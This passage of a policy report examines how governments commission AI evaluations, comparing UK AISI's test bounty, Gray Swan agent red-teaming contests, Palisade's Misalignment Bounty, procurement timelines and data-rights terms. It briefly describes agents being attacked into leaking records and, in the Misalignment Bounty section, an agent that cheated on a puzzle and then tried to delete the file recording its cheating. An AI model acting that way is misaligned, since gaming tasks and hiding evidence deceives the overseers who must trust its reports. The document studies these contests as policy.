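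METR, a non-profit evaluator that advised UK AISI on its bounty, used a different formula in its own. It paid $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete the task, so a ten-hour task earned about $3,000 however long it took to write. This encouraged entrants to work efficiently, but also to pad their tasks. To counter padding, METR paid less for repeated steps and didn't count time spent waiting for a computer. Under UK AISI's formula, padding a task earns nothing extra, but an entrant could exaggerate the hours spent developing it, so the institute's staff would have to judge how long a competent developer should have taken.

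Entrants could read the requirements in advance in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues. Each test had to run in the institute's Inspect software and score answers without human grading. Entrants had to supply the log of a run in which a person or a leading model completed at least one example. They also had to include a marker that would show whether the test had entered a model's training data, and notes for the institute's staff, who would maintain the test afterwards.

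The standard recommended but did not require some of the most important steps: consulting an expert on how a professional would do the task, making the test hard enough to last 12 to 24 months, and making sure that it measured only one ability. This is probably because staff can check a log in minutes but may argue for days about what a test measures. The size of the payment also depended on separate judging criteria, so the institute could presumably pay less for a shallow test that met the standard.

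UK AISI does not appear to have published how many entries it accepted, how much it paid in total or whether it still uses the results. Without this information, outsiders cannot work out what each accepted test cost or whether the bounty succeeded.

Both organisations later turned to contracts for similar work. METR stopped taking new entries on 18 November 2024, while the British bounty was still open. By then, METR had paid out more than $100,000, enough for about 33 ten-hour tasks. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* invited people to develop tasks as paid contractors instead. UK AISI's contract with Rethink Priorities dates from 1 July 2025, according to DSIT, less than four months after the last date for bounty submissions. The switch to contracts is weak evidence that bounties disappointed the two organisations. They may have found the people they wanted, and METR had advertised its bounty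 partly as a way to find staff.

### The contract behind the bounty

In October 2024, DSIT hired a small British company, Smarter Society, to administer an "evaluation fund" for UK AISI. Contracts Finder (2025), a government site for contract notices, lists the contract at £2.3 million, running from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025. DSIT wanted external evaluations to "massively increase" the number the institute had.

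The notice does not name the bounty, but the fund had the same purpose and covered almost the same months. About two weeks after the contract began, UK AISI was answering entrants' questions, and submissions closed 16 days before the contract ended. Smarter Society therefore probably handled the bounty's payments. The fund was probably for other work too. At £9,000 per test, £2.3 million would buy about 255 tests, which is a lot for one bounty, and the notice also refers to research on whether models comply with harmful requests.

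If this inference is right, DSIT still had to go through procurement, because it first had to hire a contractor from a pre-approved supplier list to run the bounty. A ministry that wants to pay dozens of strangers a few thousand pounds each has to confirm who they are, collect their bank details and make sure it can legally pay them. METR warned its own entrants that it might be unable to pay people in countries under US sanctions, or people in the United States whose visas did not permit paid work.

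Other government contests have relied on companies. The US Defense Department ran a bounty on AI bias through two software firms, and UK AISI ran a red-teaming contest through a third. An institute without such a company under contract would have to find one before opening a bounty.

### When is it worth entering?

Suppose an engineer expects a test to take 60 hours, and the institute values the work at £150 an hour. The institute pays £9,000 if it accepts the test and nothing otherwise. The engineer could earn £60 an hour elsewhere, which comes to £3,600 for the same 60 hours.

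If the institute only looks at finished tests, the engineer has to do all the work first. Entering then earns more on average than paid work only if the chance of acceptance is above 40%, the point at which the expected payment from a £9,000 bounty equals the £3,600 the engineer could earn elsewhere. This threshold is the engineer's usual hourly rate, £60, divided by the bounty's, £150. If the institute paid £100 an hour, the engineer would need a chance above 60%, and at £200 an hour, above 30%. A specialist who could earn £150 an hour elsewhere would gain nothing by entering at the £150 rate, even if acceptance were certain.

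Staged review improves the odds. Suppose the design takes six of the 60 hours, the institute passes a share q of designs, and it then accepts a share a of the finished tests. The engineer always gives up six hours of paid work, worth £360, but gives up the other 54, worth £3,240, only if the design passes. The expected payment is qa × £9,000 and the expected cost is £360 + £3,240q, so the engineer breaks even when

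qa = 0.04 + 0.36q

| Share of designs that pass (q) | Overall chance needed (qa) | Chance needed once the design has passed (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 22% | 44% |
| 25% | 13% | 52% |
| 10% | 8% | 76% |

If half the designs pass, the engineer needs only a 22% overall chance of being paid, down from 40%, to make entering worthwhile, because a rejection at the first stage wastes six hours of work instead of 60. But the institute can't be strict at both stages. If it passes only a quarter of designs, it has to accept more than half of the finished tests to keep entry worthwhile. UK AISI presumably helped make entry worthwhile by giving feedback during the building stage and promising to try to tell entrants early how likely they were to be paid.

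If the engineer also had to spend £2,000 on computing, without staged review or any help from the institute, the total cost would be £5,600 and the chance needed would rise from 40% to 62%.

Entrants have to guess all these chances, and a new programme has no past results to guide them. An institute running a second bounty could help them at no cost by publishing the acceptance rate of the first. The calculation also treats a 40% chance of £9,000 as equal to a certain £3,600, but the certain sum is worth more to someone who has rent to pay.

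### Contests that pay people to find failures

UK AISI has also paid for red-teaming by sponsoring a contest, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants tried to make anonymous AI agents break their rules in simulated settings, for example by revealing another person's medical records. The contest covered 22 models and 44 kinds of misbehaviour, with new kinds added each week.

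Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded. Prizes totaled $171,800, or about $2.77 per success. A contractor would be very unlikely to match that price, but it excludes the cost of the platform, computing and judges, and many of the successes were probably similar.

According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the organisers gave $86,000 to the entrants with the most successes and $25,800 to those who were first to produce every misbehaviour in a weekly batch on a given model. Another $45,000 went into pools that entrants shared in proportion to their successes. For example, if a $15,000 pool had 3,000 successes, each would earn $5. The remaining $15,000 went to newcomers and people who found harmless requests that a model wrongly refused.

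Every success earns a share of the pool, so weaker entrants have a reason to continue. Unlike with an open-ended bounty, the organiser knows the total cost before the contest starts, which would also make the design workable under the US prize law.

The mixture also changed who earned the most. The winner received $7,332 in total, while the entrant in fourth place received $9,262. The top five all finished with 924 successes, and only speed separated them. That total equals 44 kinds of misbehaviour on 21 models, so they had probably produced every kind on all but one of the models and had little left to achieve in the contest.

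A contest can also show whether a failure to break a model is evidence that the model is robust, because the same people attack many models. In this contest, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of conversations with the most robust model and 6.5% with the least robust. If the entrants had failed completely against one model but kept succeeding against the rest, the sponsors would have had good evidence that the failure was due to the model's robustness rather than the entrants' lack of skill.

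The American centre, CAISI, has taken part in these contests but has not been the main sponsor. It was a co-judge in 2025, and later helped to analyse a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on every model. In return for its help, CAISI receives contest data, including the entrants' strategies, which it can use to improve its own tests. Such contests have since become routine, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of a Gray Swan contest, in partnership with both institutes, between late 2025 and August 2026.

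Two smaller contests looked for things that are harder to define. Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran one in August and September 2025 to collect examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards, worth $3,750 altogether. In the winning entry, an agent that had to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to do it, then tried to delete the file that recorded its cheating.

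The US Defense Department's contest ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 and offered $24,000 to people who found bias against legally protected groups in a chatbot. ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran the contest, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* (securingdev), the first-place winner's account, reports that the first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for the final round, where the top three received most of the money. Filling all 35 places would have taken at least 175 valid findings before anyone could compete for a prize.

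| Contest | Entries | Who or what won | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI bounty | Not published | Not published | About £3,000–£15,000 per accepted test |
| UK AISI and Gray Swan challenge | 1.8 million attempts | 161 people | $171,800 |
| Misalignment Bounty | 295 submissions | 9 submissions | $3,750 |
| Defense Department bias bounty | At least 150, all from the winner | Mostly the top three people | $24,000 |

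Contests like these can show that a failure is possible, but they are poor at measuring how often it happens. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could keep refining a submission until it met the criteria, which is different from encountering misbehaviour in ordinary use. A government can therefore learn almost nothing about how often agents misbehave from nine striking cases out of 295. The success rates in the Gray Swan contest also depended on who entered and how hard they tried, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the risk from any one of them.

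### The cost of checking entries

Suppose 100 people send UK AISI a design, 40 designs pass, and the institute accepts 20 finished tests. If a researcher needs one hour to review a design and eight hours to review a finished test, review takes 100 + 320 = 420 hours, or 21 hours for each accepted test. If all 100 people had submitted finished tests straight away, review would have taken 800 hours. Staged review therefore saves the institute's time as well as the entrants', but 420 hours is still about three months' work for one researcher.

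Judging the Gray Swan contest's 1.8 million attempts by hand would have taken 30,000 hours at one minute each. The organisers instead used AI judges that responded immediately, which UK AISI helped to calibrate. Entrants could appeal decisions to the institute's experts, who only had to look at disputed cases.

When the organisers turned the results into a benchmark, they rechecked the AI judges' decisions with a stricter AI judge, then took up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and misbehaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that 4,700 attacks remained. With 22 models and 44 kinds of misbehaviour, the limit of five allowed at most 4,840 attacks, so it explains most of the reduction. The prize money works out to about $37 for each attack in the benchmark, still far less than an expert's hourly fee.

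AI judges worked there because the organisers could define success in advance as the agent disclosing the record. The Misalignment Bounty, by contrast, had eight criteria, including novelty, plausibility and the potential to go viral. Palisade made submissions easier to compare by requiring a standard software package that its staff could run. It used an AI judge to pick out real misbehaviour. People still analysed every example and chose the winners, which they could do because there were 295 submissions rather than 295,000.

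The Defense Department's contest had the most trouble, because its organisers had no settled way to decide what counted as bias. The winner, who submitted 150 findings, complained that reviewers rejected some because the chatbot had used words such as "might" or "likely", and rejected others without explanation. Reviewers classed about a dozen findings as valid, then reversed the decision when the winner asked them to correct the priority rating. The organisers also changed some rules before the final round. The winner had an obvious interest in the outcome, but was grateful to the organisers and raised much the same complaints with them in a friendly meeting afterwards. When criteria keep changing, entrants can't estimate their chance of acceptance, so even a contest that pays well can lose good ones.

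Since then, AI has made it much easier to produce entries that look serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. According to LWN, a Linux news site, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried to deal with a flood of worthless AI-written reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl ended its bounty in January 2026.

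An institute that reopened a bounty for tests now would face the same problem. AI could write a plausible design in minutes and a test that passes the automatic checks soon after, while a researcher would still need hours to find out whether the test measures anything. Gray Swan required entrants to write every attack by hand, but that rule is difficult to enforce and would make little sense for software development. The institute could more practically limit each person to two designs and reject any test whose log it could not reproduce. A refundable deposit would also deter careless entries, though it would keep out some people with little money.

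AI also makes it harder to base payment on hours. If an engineer with an AI agent can build a 60-hour test in ten hours, the institute has to decide whether to pay £9,000 or £1,500. METR's formula avoids this problem because it depends on the finished task.

### Paying twice for the same idea

Entrants who work separately on the same published criteria will often have the same idea, particularly if the organiser gives an example. UK AISI used self-copying as the example in its call and probably received several designs for it. Because entrants submitted designs first, the institute could spot the overlap before anyone spent 54 hours building, and suggest that two people work together.

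Gray Swan counted only one success per entrant for each misbehaviour on each model, so nobody could earn more by repeating a trick on the same model for the same misbehaviour. Two entrants could still be paid for the same trick, but they were not allowed to share their methods until 30 days after the contest. A few duplicates are harmless when each success costs about $3, but would be a serious waste at £9,000 each.

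It also helps to tell entrants which findings the organiser no longer needs. The Defense Department's winner suggested that the organisers announce when they had seen enough of one kind of finding. This would have saved reviewers from reading more of the same, and entrants from writing it.

### Work that needs secrecy or clearance

An institute has to publish a bounty's criteria, so it cannot use one when the criteria are sensitive. UK AISI tests models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, but its bounty covered only autonomous systems tests and scaffolds. A public call for questions about making a virus more dangerous would invite strangers to write hazardous material and would reveal what the government was worried about.

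Less sensitive tests also need protection from contamination. METR told entrants to post nothing about their tasks online, keep their files private and avoid AI assistants that might train on their conversations. UK AISI's entrants worked in a private copy of the institute's template and gave a reviewer access. These precautions work only if entrants follow them, including those whose work the institute rejects. The licence terms determine what rejected entrants may do with a test, but they will still know what it contains.

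Gray Swan's solution is to run private contests as well. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company vets participants and has them sign nondisclosure agreements. Some of these private contests use models without safeguards, while the public ones use only safeguarded versions. An institute could do the same with people who hold security clearance. It would still pay by results but would lose most of the unknown talent that makes a bounty attractive, and the arrangement would closely resemble a pre-approved supplier list.

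### Who can afford unpaid work?

In the example with 100 designs and 20 accepted tests, entrants spend 600 hours on designs and 2,160 hours on building. The institute pays for 1,200 of these 2,760 hours, leaving 1,560 unpaid. Without staged review, entrants would work 6,000 hours, 4,800 of them unpaid.

Of the almost 2,000 people who entered the Gray Swan challenge, 161 received money, and about 31% of it went to the top ten. The average participant made 900 attempts and earned $86, which is less than $6 an hour if each attempt took one minute. People with a secure income or a lot of free time can accept such low and uncertain pay more easily than freelancers can, and a small non-profit would find it hard to justify to its donors.

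Some organisers have offered rewards besides the main prizes. Gray Swan reserved $100 each for 50 newcomers who found their first failure, and the ten best entrants could get faster job interviews at the company or at UK AISI. METR offered some entrants a shortcut through its hiring process. An interview may be worth more than the prize to someone starting a career, but it does little to attract an expert who already has a good job.

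Nationality can also exclude people. The most successful entrant in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn. If CAISI had paid the prizes, the US prize law would probably have barred the lawyer from winning cash. Company-run contests with several sponsors can be open to more people.

Attracting good entrants is also becoming harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to test leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The company's October 2026 contest offered $300,000, about 75% more than its 2025 challenge. Gray Swan has also added easier exercises that run all year, and certificates that people can show employers.

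An institute could reduce the unpaid work by paying for good designs, for example £1,000 for each one it shortlisted, whether or not the finished test passed. In the earlier example, with half the designs passing, the overall chance of acceptance an engineer needs would fall from 22% to about 16%. Paying for 40 shortlisted designs would cost £40,000, compared with £180,000 for the 20 accepted tests. The institute would bear part of the risk of failure, as it would under a procurement contract that paid for a design before ordering the full test.

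## How long does each instrument take?

The UK bounty ran for 130 days, from its launch on 5 November 2024 to the deadline for finished work on 15 March 2025. The European Commission's AI Act tender took 280 days, from an advance notice on 28 April 2025 to the winner's announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, on 2 February 2026. The gap in time to finished work is wider than these totals suggest, because the bounty's total includes producing the tests, while the tender's contractor still had its work to do.

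### From closing date to decision

The comparison is fairer if each instrument's time runs from the day entries closed to the day the government chose a winner or the work began.

| Programme | Entries closed | Decision, start or announcement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act tender | 25 August 2025 | 2 February 2026 | 161 |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 26 November 2024 | 3 April 2025 | 128 |
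| NIST chemical and biological agreements | 17 June 2025 | 14 August 2025 | 58 |
| UK contract for safeguard surveys | 16 September 2024 | 11 November 2024 | 56 |
| UK contract for research services | 12 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 37 |
| UK bounty, design stage | 14 December 2024 | 19 January 2025 | 36 |
| UK contract to administer the evaluation fund | 9 October 2024 | 21 October 2024 | 12 |

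Procurement contracts took both the longest and the shortest time, so the choice of instrument explains little of the difference. The size of the competition probably explains more. The Commission was awarding six lots, and reviewers read more than 300 applications for the systemic grants. DSIT needed one company to administer a fund, and Contracts Finder shows that work started on the day of the award. The other two British contracts in the table were also for UK AISI. BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) lists one for research on how attackers might get round models' defences, and Contracts Finder (2025) lists the other.

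The Commission may have decided well before February. Technopolis Group's work on another lot runs until the end of 2028, so if that contract also lasts three years, it began around the start of 2026. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) reported on 17 July that the tender was open, so bidders had at least 39 days to form consortia and write proposals.

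### What takes the time

The law requires some of the delay. In an open competition under Britain's Procurement Act, suppliers generally get at least 25 days to bid if the buyer publishes all the documents at once, and 30 if some come later, according to the guidance page *Open procedure/competitive flexible procedure*. The buyer must then announce its choice at least eight working days before signing, a standstill that gives losing bidders time to object. Together, the two periods take at least 35 days, not counting the time needed to evaluate bids.

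A buyer can shorten the bidding period by announcing the competition between 40 days and 12 months in advance. The early notice need not delay anything if officials are still writing the specification, and it may attract more suppliers. Open Contracting Partnership's *The UK Procurement Act one year on* (2026) found an average of 4.7 bids when buyers had given early notice or consulted the market, and 3.8 when they had not. But buyers may be more likely to take these steps for contracts that would have attracted more bids anyway.

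Most of the time taken to award the systemic grants came after peer review. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened the call on 15 October 2024 and announced the winners 170 days later. Applicants had 42 days to apply, and outside reviewers took about three weeks to produce a shortlist. Shortlisted applicants then had until 9 January to send detailed budgets, information about their partners and documents for due diligence (the checks a funder makes before it pays an organisation). The expert panel's assessment and AISI's final choice took another 84 days.

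Only shortlisted applicants had to submit detailed budgets, which spared more than 200 unsuccessful applicants from writing one, but the panel then had to wait for those budgets. The Alignment Project, in which the institute's researchers helped applicants improve their proposals, took even longer, about seven months from opening to announcing the winners.

Awarding a contract without competition still involves some delay. DSIT published the award notice for Mila's contract for the *International AI Safety Report* 26 days after the notice that it intended to award it.

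### Official figures

The closest American statistic is procurement administrative lead time, the number of days from when an agency requests offers to when it signs the contract. For Pentagon awards above $250,000 in fiscal years 2019 to 2022, GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) reports a median of 97 days for stand-alone contracts, 179 for contracts that allow later orders, and 21 for orders under existing contracts.

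The figure for orders is misleadingly low for a buyer of evaluations, because the Defense Logistics Agency places many routine supply orders by computer in less than a day. At the Army, Navy and Air Force, the median order took between 38 and 50 days. The figures also leave out the time officials spend on market research and writing the specification.

*Procurement Administrative Lead Time*, a planning guide from the Marine Corps command MCIWEST, counts time from an earlier point, when the purchasing office accepts a complete request. It allows 30 days for purchases under $250,000 and 150 days for services worth up to $7 million. By that schedule, NIST's $331,800 order from SecureBio would have taken about five months as a new contract.

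Britain has no comparable official average. ONS, the national statistics agency, told an enquirer that it did not hold one. The notices required by the Procurement Act should make it possible to calculate one, but the Open Contracting Partnership's review of the first year did not include it. Tracker Intelligence's *How Long Does It Take to Award a Tender?* gives a usual range of 30 to more than 90 days. This is only a rough guide, because the company sells procurement data and does not give a separate figure for research.

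### Doing the slow part in advance

A pre-approved supplier list saves time because its suppliers have already passed the basic checks. Buying from one doesn't normally require a standstill period either. DSIT used one to choose the evaluation fund's administrator in 12 days and for the research contract that took 37 days.

Creating a list or an ordering agreement takes time too. Suppose an agency needs 179 days to set one up and 50 days for each order, while a separate contract would take 97 days. The first purchase then takes 229 days instead of 97, but each later one is 47 days faster. By the fourth purchase, the total time is lower than with separate contracts (379 days against 388). An institute that expects to buy only once or twice would do better to use a list that another part of government has already set up, as DSIT did.

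Holding a competition among the approved suppliers reduces the time saved. For orders under existing agreements, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, a US Treasury agency, has targets of 25 business days without competition and 70 with it, a difference of about nine weeks (*Quarterly Performance Metrics*, 2026). The agency met these targets for nearly all its orders in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, so they are realistic.

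NIST saved time in another way, by using simplified acquisition procedures for its chemical and biological agreements. These procedures let an agency compare quotations without a formal scoring plan or several rounds of negotiation. NIST signed the agreements 58 days after the deadline, but work could not begin until it placed orders.

A slow choice can also leave less time for the work. All three British contracts in the table ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year, probably because the money was for that year. The fund's administrator had 161 days, while the supplier that started on 19 December had 102.

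### When does the institute get a test?

The best evidence on delivery time under a contract comes from early 2024, when the government hired Rethink Priorities without a competition to create "suites of tasks" for evaluating AI systems (Contracts Finder, 2024). It awarded the contract on 1 January, and work began a week later. The contract ended on 29 March, after an extension that raised its value by half to about £233,000. If the tasks arrived by then, delivery took at most 88 days from the award. The notice doesn't show how long the two sides had talked before the award, or how good the tasks were.

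The bounty took somewhat longer. UK AISI hoped to have most of the work by 15 February 2025, 102 days after the launch, and its staff still had to judge the submissions. The evaluation fund probably paid for the bounty, in which case the institute also had to hire the fund's administrator first. The last tests were due 157 days after the closing date for the administrator's contract.

The European tender had produced no new tests when FAR.AI announced its win, and the contractors' work starts with risk modelling. Even if they had skipped that step and built a test in five months, it would have arrived about 430 days after the advance notice. The Commission could get a test sooner by using an existing one, such as SecureBio's virology test.

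Grants take even longer, and they may not lead to a test at all. A one-year project under the systemic scheme would have finished about 535 days after the call opened, although its researchers might have shared early versions of their work.

| Route | Period counted | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Contract without competition | Award to end of contract | 88 |
| UK bounty | Launch to last date for finished work | 130 |
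| EU tender | Advance notice to first new test, if building takes five months | About 430 |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Call to end of a one-year project | About 535 |

A typical bounty test takes 30 to 75 hours to develop, far less work than a mock company network. Building a large test may take longer than procurement, in which case a faster way of buying would save only a small part of the total time.

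### How quickly do tests go out of date?

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. It is a simulated company network for testing whether models can hack a well-defended target. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November 2026. With its safeguards off, the model broke in on all 12 runs, once in just over five hours. A configuration error gave it some extra access at the start, but the institute had deliberately left no easy way in. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

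AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December, about eight months after the institute reported the first model to complete its small, weakly defended network. The Commission's tender took longer than that to go from advance notice to the announcement of a winner.

UK AISI also measures how long a cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability, where the length of a task is the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, or about 143 days, it grows over d days by a factor of

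2^(d/143)

The length of task that models can complete would grow by about 6% in the 12 days DSIT took to choose the fund's administrator. It would more than double over the 170 days of the systemic grants competition and almost quadruple over the tender's 280 days.

This makes it hard to specify a test that will last the 12 to 24 months the institute recommended to bounty entrants. At the same rate of progress, a test needs tasks about six times as long as current models can complete to last 12 months, and about 34 times as long to last 24 months. If models can now do tasks that take an expert three hours, the test would need tasks of about 18 hours and 100 hours, respectively. A further six months between specification and first use would raise the 12-month figure from 18 hours to about 43.

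These figures come from a narrow set of cyber tasks and may not apply to other fields, such as virology. They may be too low for cyber tests, since the institute has found recent models exceeded its earlier trends.

A test can remain useful after a model solves it. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in a median of 42.6 hours for $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 15.4 hours for $168. The institute can still use Zero Energy to compare the speed and cost of attacks, and to see when other developers' models catch up. It needs a harder range to find out what the strongest models still cannot do.

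## Who owns the tests, and who decides whether they stay secret?

A test that should last a year can become useless within days if its questions get into a model's training data. Whether an institute can prevent this depends on its funding terms for the test, which cover four separate rights.

Ownership is legal title to the questions, answer keys and code, usually through copyright. A licence lets the government use, copy or change a test that someone else owns. The right to publish lets its holder release the test to anyone. The right to exclude lets its holder stop others, including the people who wrote the test, from sharing it.

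For a private test, the most important right is the right to stop others from using or disclosing it. An institute that forgot to get a licence can buy one later. But if a supplier has posted 300 virology questions online, the institute could own the copyright and still have no usable test. It could get the web page taken down, but it couldn't remove the questions from models already trained on them. Copyright also protects wording rather than ideas, so a developer could lawfully train on paraphrases. An institute with only a licence and a firm promise of secrecy from the supplier would be much better off.

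For scaffolds, by contrast, a licence to use and adapt them is usually enough, because a developer that has seen an institute's scaffold gains little unfair advantage in a test.

### American contracts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for US government purchases, and the government has been rewriting it since 2025. Agencies already follow the new text through "deviations", formal permissions to depart from the published regulation. In March 2026, the published version still had the old instructions on data rights, in *27.409 Solicitation provisions and contract clauses*. The FAR Council proposed a permanent replacement on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. It gave no date for the final rule.

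The clauses that matter most for tests have not changed, but the instructions on when to use them have. *Class Deviation for FAR Part 27 in Support of Executive Order 14275* (Campbell, 2025), which puts the new text into effect at the Labor Department, lists the general data-rights clause, the "special works" clause and the main patent clause among those kept word for word.

Under the general clause, 52.227-14, "data" means recorded information in any form, so it covers questions, answer keys, software and logs. The government gets unlimited rights in data that the contractor first produces under the contract, so it can use, change or publish that data for any purpose. The contractor normally needs permission to claim copyright, except in journal articles. If the agency gives permission, it keeps a broad licence but loses the right to distribute software to the public. An agency that plans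 to publish a benchmark with its scoring software should therefore be careful about giving permission.

The general clause suits a private test poorly because it also lets the contractor use and publish the data unless the law or the contract forbids it. CAISI could do almost anything with the 300 questions, but without such a restriction it could not stop the contractor from posting them.

The special works clause, 52.227-17, reverses this. The contractor may not use, release or publish what it produces without written permission, and the agency can require it to hand over the copyright. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, prescribes this clause when a contract is mainly for producing data for the government's internal use, or when the government has a specific need to limit distribution. One of its examples, software whose release could harm an agency's mission, fits a private test of self-copying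 well. Another is a compilation of data whose early release could harm "regulatory or enforcement activities". Virology questions fit that example less well, because CAISI is not a regulator and the example excludes data from the contractor's own research. But these are only examples, and CAISI could still justify the clause by its need to keep the questions secret.

The rewrite has made the instructions less consistent. Campbell describes the approach to special works as "fundamentally altered", because officials must now address the government's rights in each contract and may negotiate special terms. Yet a later passage still includes an instruction to insert the old clause. CAISI would be safest inserting it and then negotiating any exceptions. If an official negotiated terms without the clause and forgot to mention secrecy, the supplier could probably publish.

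The standard US terms for commercial services, which NIST used for its chemical and biological agreements, have no equivalent of the special works clause. NIST would have had to add that clause, or something like it, to keep new questions secret.

Universities have extra protection when they do unclassified basic or applied research under contract. The agency may not restrict what they report unless a statute allows it, though it may restrict the release of software meant for practical use. An agency that wants a university to keep its work secret should therefore order a finished set of questions rather than research into how to write them.

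### Tests that the supplier already has

Specialists often bring tests they have already paid to develop, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Under the general American data-rights clause, a contractor can withhold confidential data that it developed at private expense and deliver only a description of what the product does and how it connects to other systems. An agency that needs the test questions must require the contractor to deliver them.

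The government then gets "limited rights", which generally allow internal use but not disclosure outside the government, except for purposes named in the contract. An agency can add evaluation by non-government evaluators as one of those purposes. If CAISI wanted an outside virologist to check an existing test, it would need to include that purpose in the contract or get the supplier's permission. For confidential software, such as a scaffold, the equivalent rights let an agency run and adapt the software on the computers it bought the software for, but not publish it.

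Suppliers also need to label what they deliver. If a question bank arrives with no restrictive notice and no copyright notice, the agency may presume that it has unlimited rights. The supplier has six months to ask to add the notice at its own expense, and must show that it left the notice off by accident. A late notice doesn't help if the agency has already released the questions without restriction. A missing label could do serious harm to a small non-profit whose question bank is its main asset.

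An agency can also leave the questions with the supplier and include a term that lets it inspect data at the supplier's premises for up to three years after it accepts the last delivery. The inspector can be an outside expert, and the supplier can ask for a different one if it shows a likely conflict of interest. Keeping the questions there means fewer copies could leak, but the agency can't run the test without the supplier's help.

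### American grants, prizes and unpaid agreements

Under 2 CFR 200.315, part of the government-wide rules on federal awards, a grant recipient owns what it creates. The government gets a free, permanent licence to use any copyrighted work for federal purposes, and it can obtain and publish the data. The same rule covers cooperative agreements, so CAISI would not own a test just because its staff helped design it.

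That rule doesn't require the recipient to keep a test secret. CAISI could add a secrecy condition, but a grant whose recipient must deliver a secret test for the government's own use looks very much like a purchase.

The choice of instrument makes less difference to patents. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets non-profits and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money, whether it comes through a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. The government gets a free licence and can, in limited circumstances, require the owner to license others. The new FAR text allows an agency to take ownership under a contract instead if, for example, a foreign government controls the contractor. Patents rarely matter for a set of questions, but they could matter for a new method of running tests securely.

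An agency that offers a prize gets no rights without the winners' written consent, so it needs to agree a licence with them. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), each partner normally keeps what it brought. Federal law also lets a laboratory protect commercially valuable information developed under a CRADA from disclosure for up to five years.

Anyone can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency can refuse to release classified material or confidential commercial information that a supplier gave it. An unclassified test that the government owns is harder to protect. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2011, the exemption for internal agency rules has covered only personnel matters, so CAISI would need another ground for refusing. A test might therefore be easier to keep secret if the supplier owned it and treated it as confidential.

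### European and British terms

The Commission's standard service contract transfers ownership of the results to the EU and gives it a licence to any older material they contain. EU agencies buy on similar terms. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *General Conditions to the Purchase Order* add detailed confidentiality duties, which last for as long as the information remains confidential. The supplier must get a written commitment from its staff and return all copies on request.

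The same conditions cap a supplier's liability for a leak caused by ordinary carelessness at three times the value of the order, or €300,000 on an order of €100,000. If the leak is deliberate or due to gross negligence, the supplier is liable for the whole loss. Damages could pay for a replacement test, but they couldn't make up for the months spent building the first one.

Under the European Commission's grant agreement for Horizon Europe, researchers own their results and must make them public as soon as feasible, with open access to their papers. They should make data as open as possible, but can keep some of it closed to protect security or other legitimate interests. They could use this exception to keep dangerous test questions secret, though the Commission would still not own the questions.

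The AI Office therefore needed a contract to get evaluation tools that the European Commission called "private to the Commission". Even with a contract, people outside the Commission will see some of the tools, because six organisations are working on the CBRN lot and whoever writes a question knows it.

Under the British government's model short-form contract, the buyer owns whatever the supplier creates, and each side keeps what it already owned. The supplier licenses any older material the buyer needs to use the work. Some versions also give the supplier a permanent licence to reuse the new material, and an institute buying a private test should delete that licence from the contract. The templates for larger contracts offer other options, including ownership by the supplier.

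Recipients of the Systemic AI Safety Grants owned their results but had to release software openly. The AI Safety Institute also required them to make "every reasonable effort" to share their findings with the public. An exception to either duty needed written agreement from UKRI, the funding body. A team that built a hazardous test could have asked for an exception to keep it secret, but that would have departed from the purpose of the scheme.

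UK AISI's bounty set separate intellectual property and payment terms for scaffolds and for tests. The institute offered to buy or license scaffolds. Black and colleagues report that accepted tests moved into the institute's private repository. To maintain them there, the institute needed at least the right to copy and change the code. A licence would have been enough if the entrant also promised to keep the test secret.

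The institute required every entrant to include the same unaltered string of characters as a marker for detecting contamination, but it published that string on the public page explaining the requirement. A model that can recite the string may have trained on a leaked test or only on the public page. A different secret string for each test would show which one had leaked, though neither kind of string prevents leaks.

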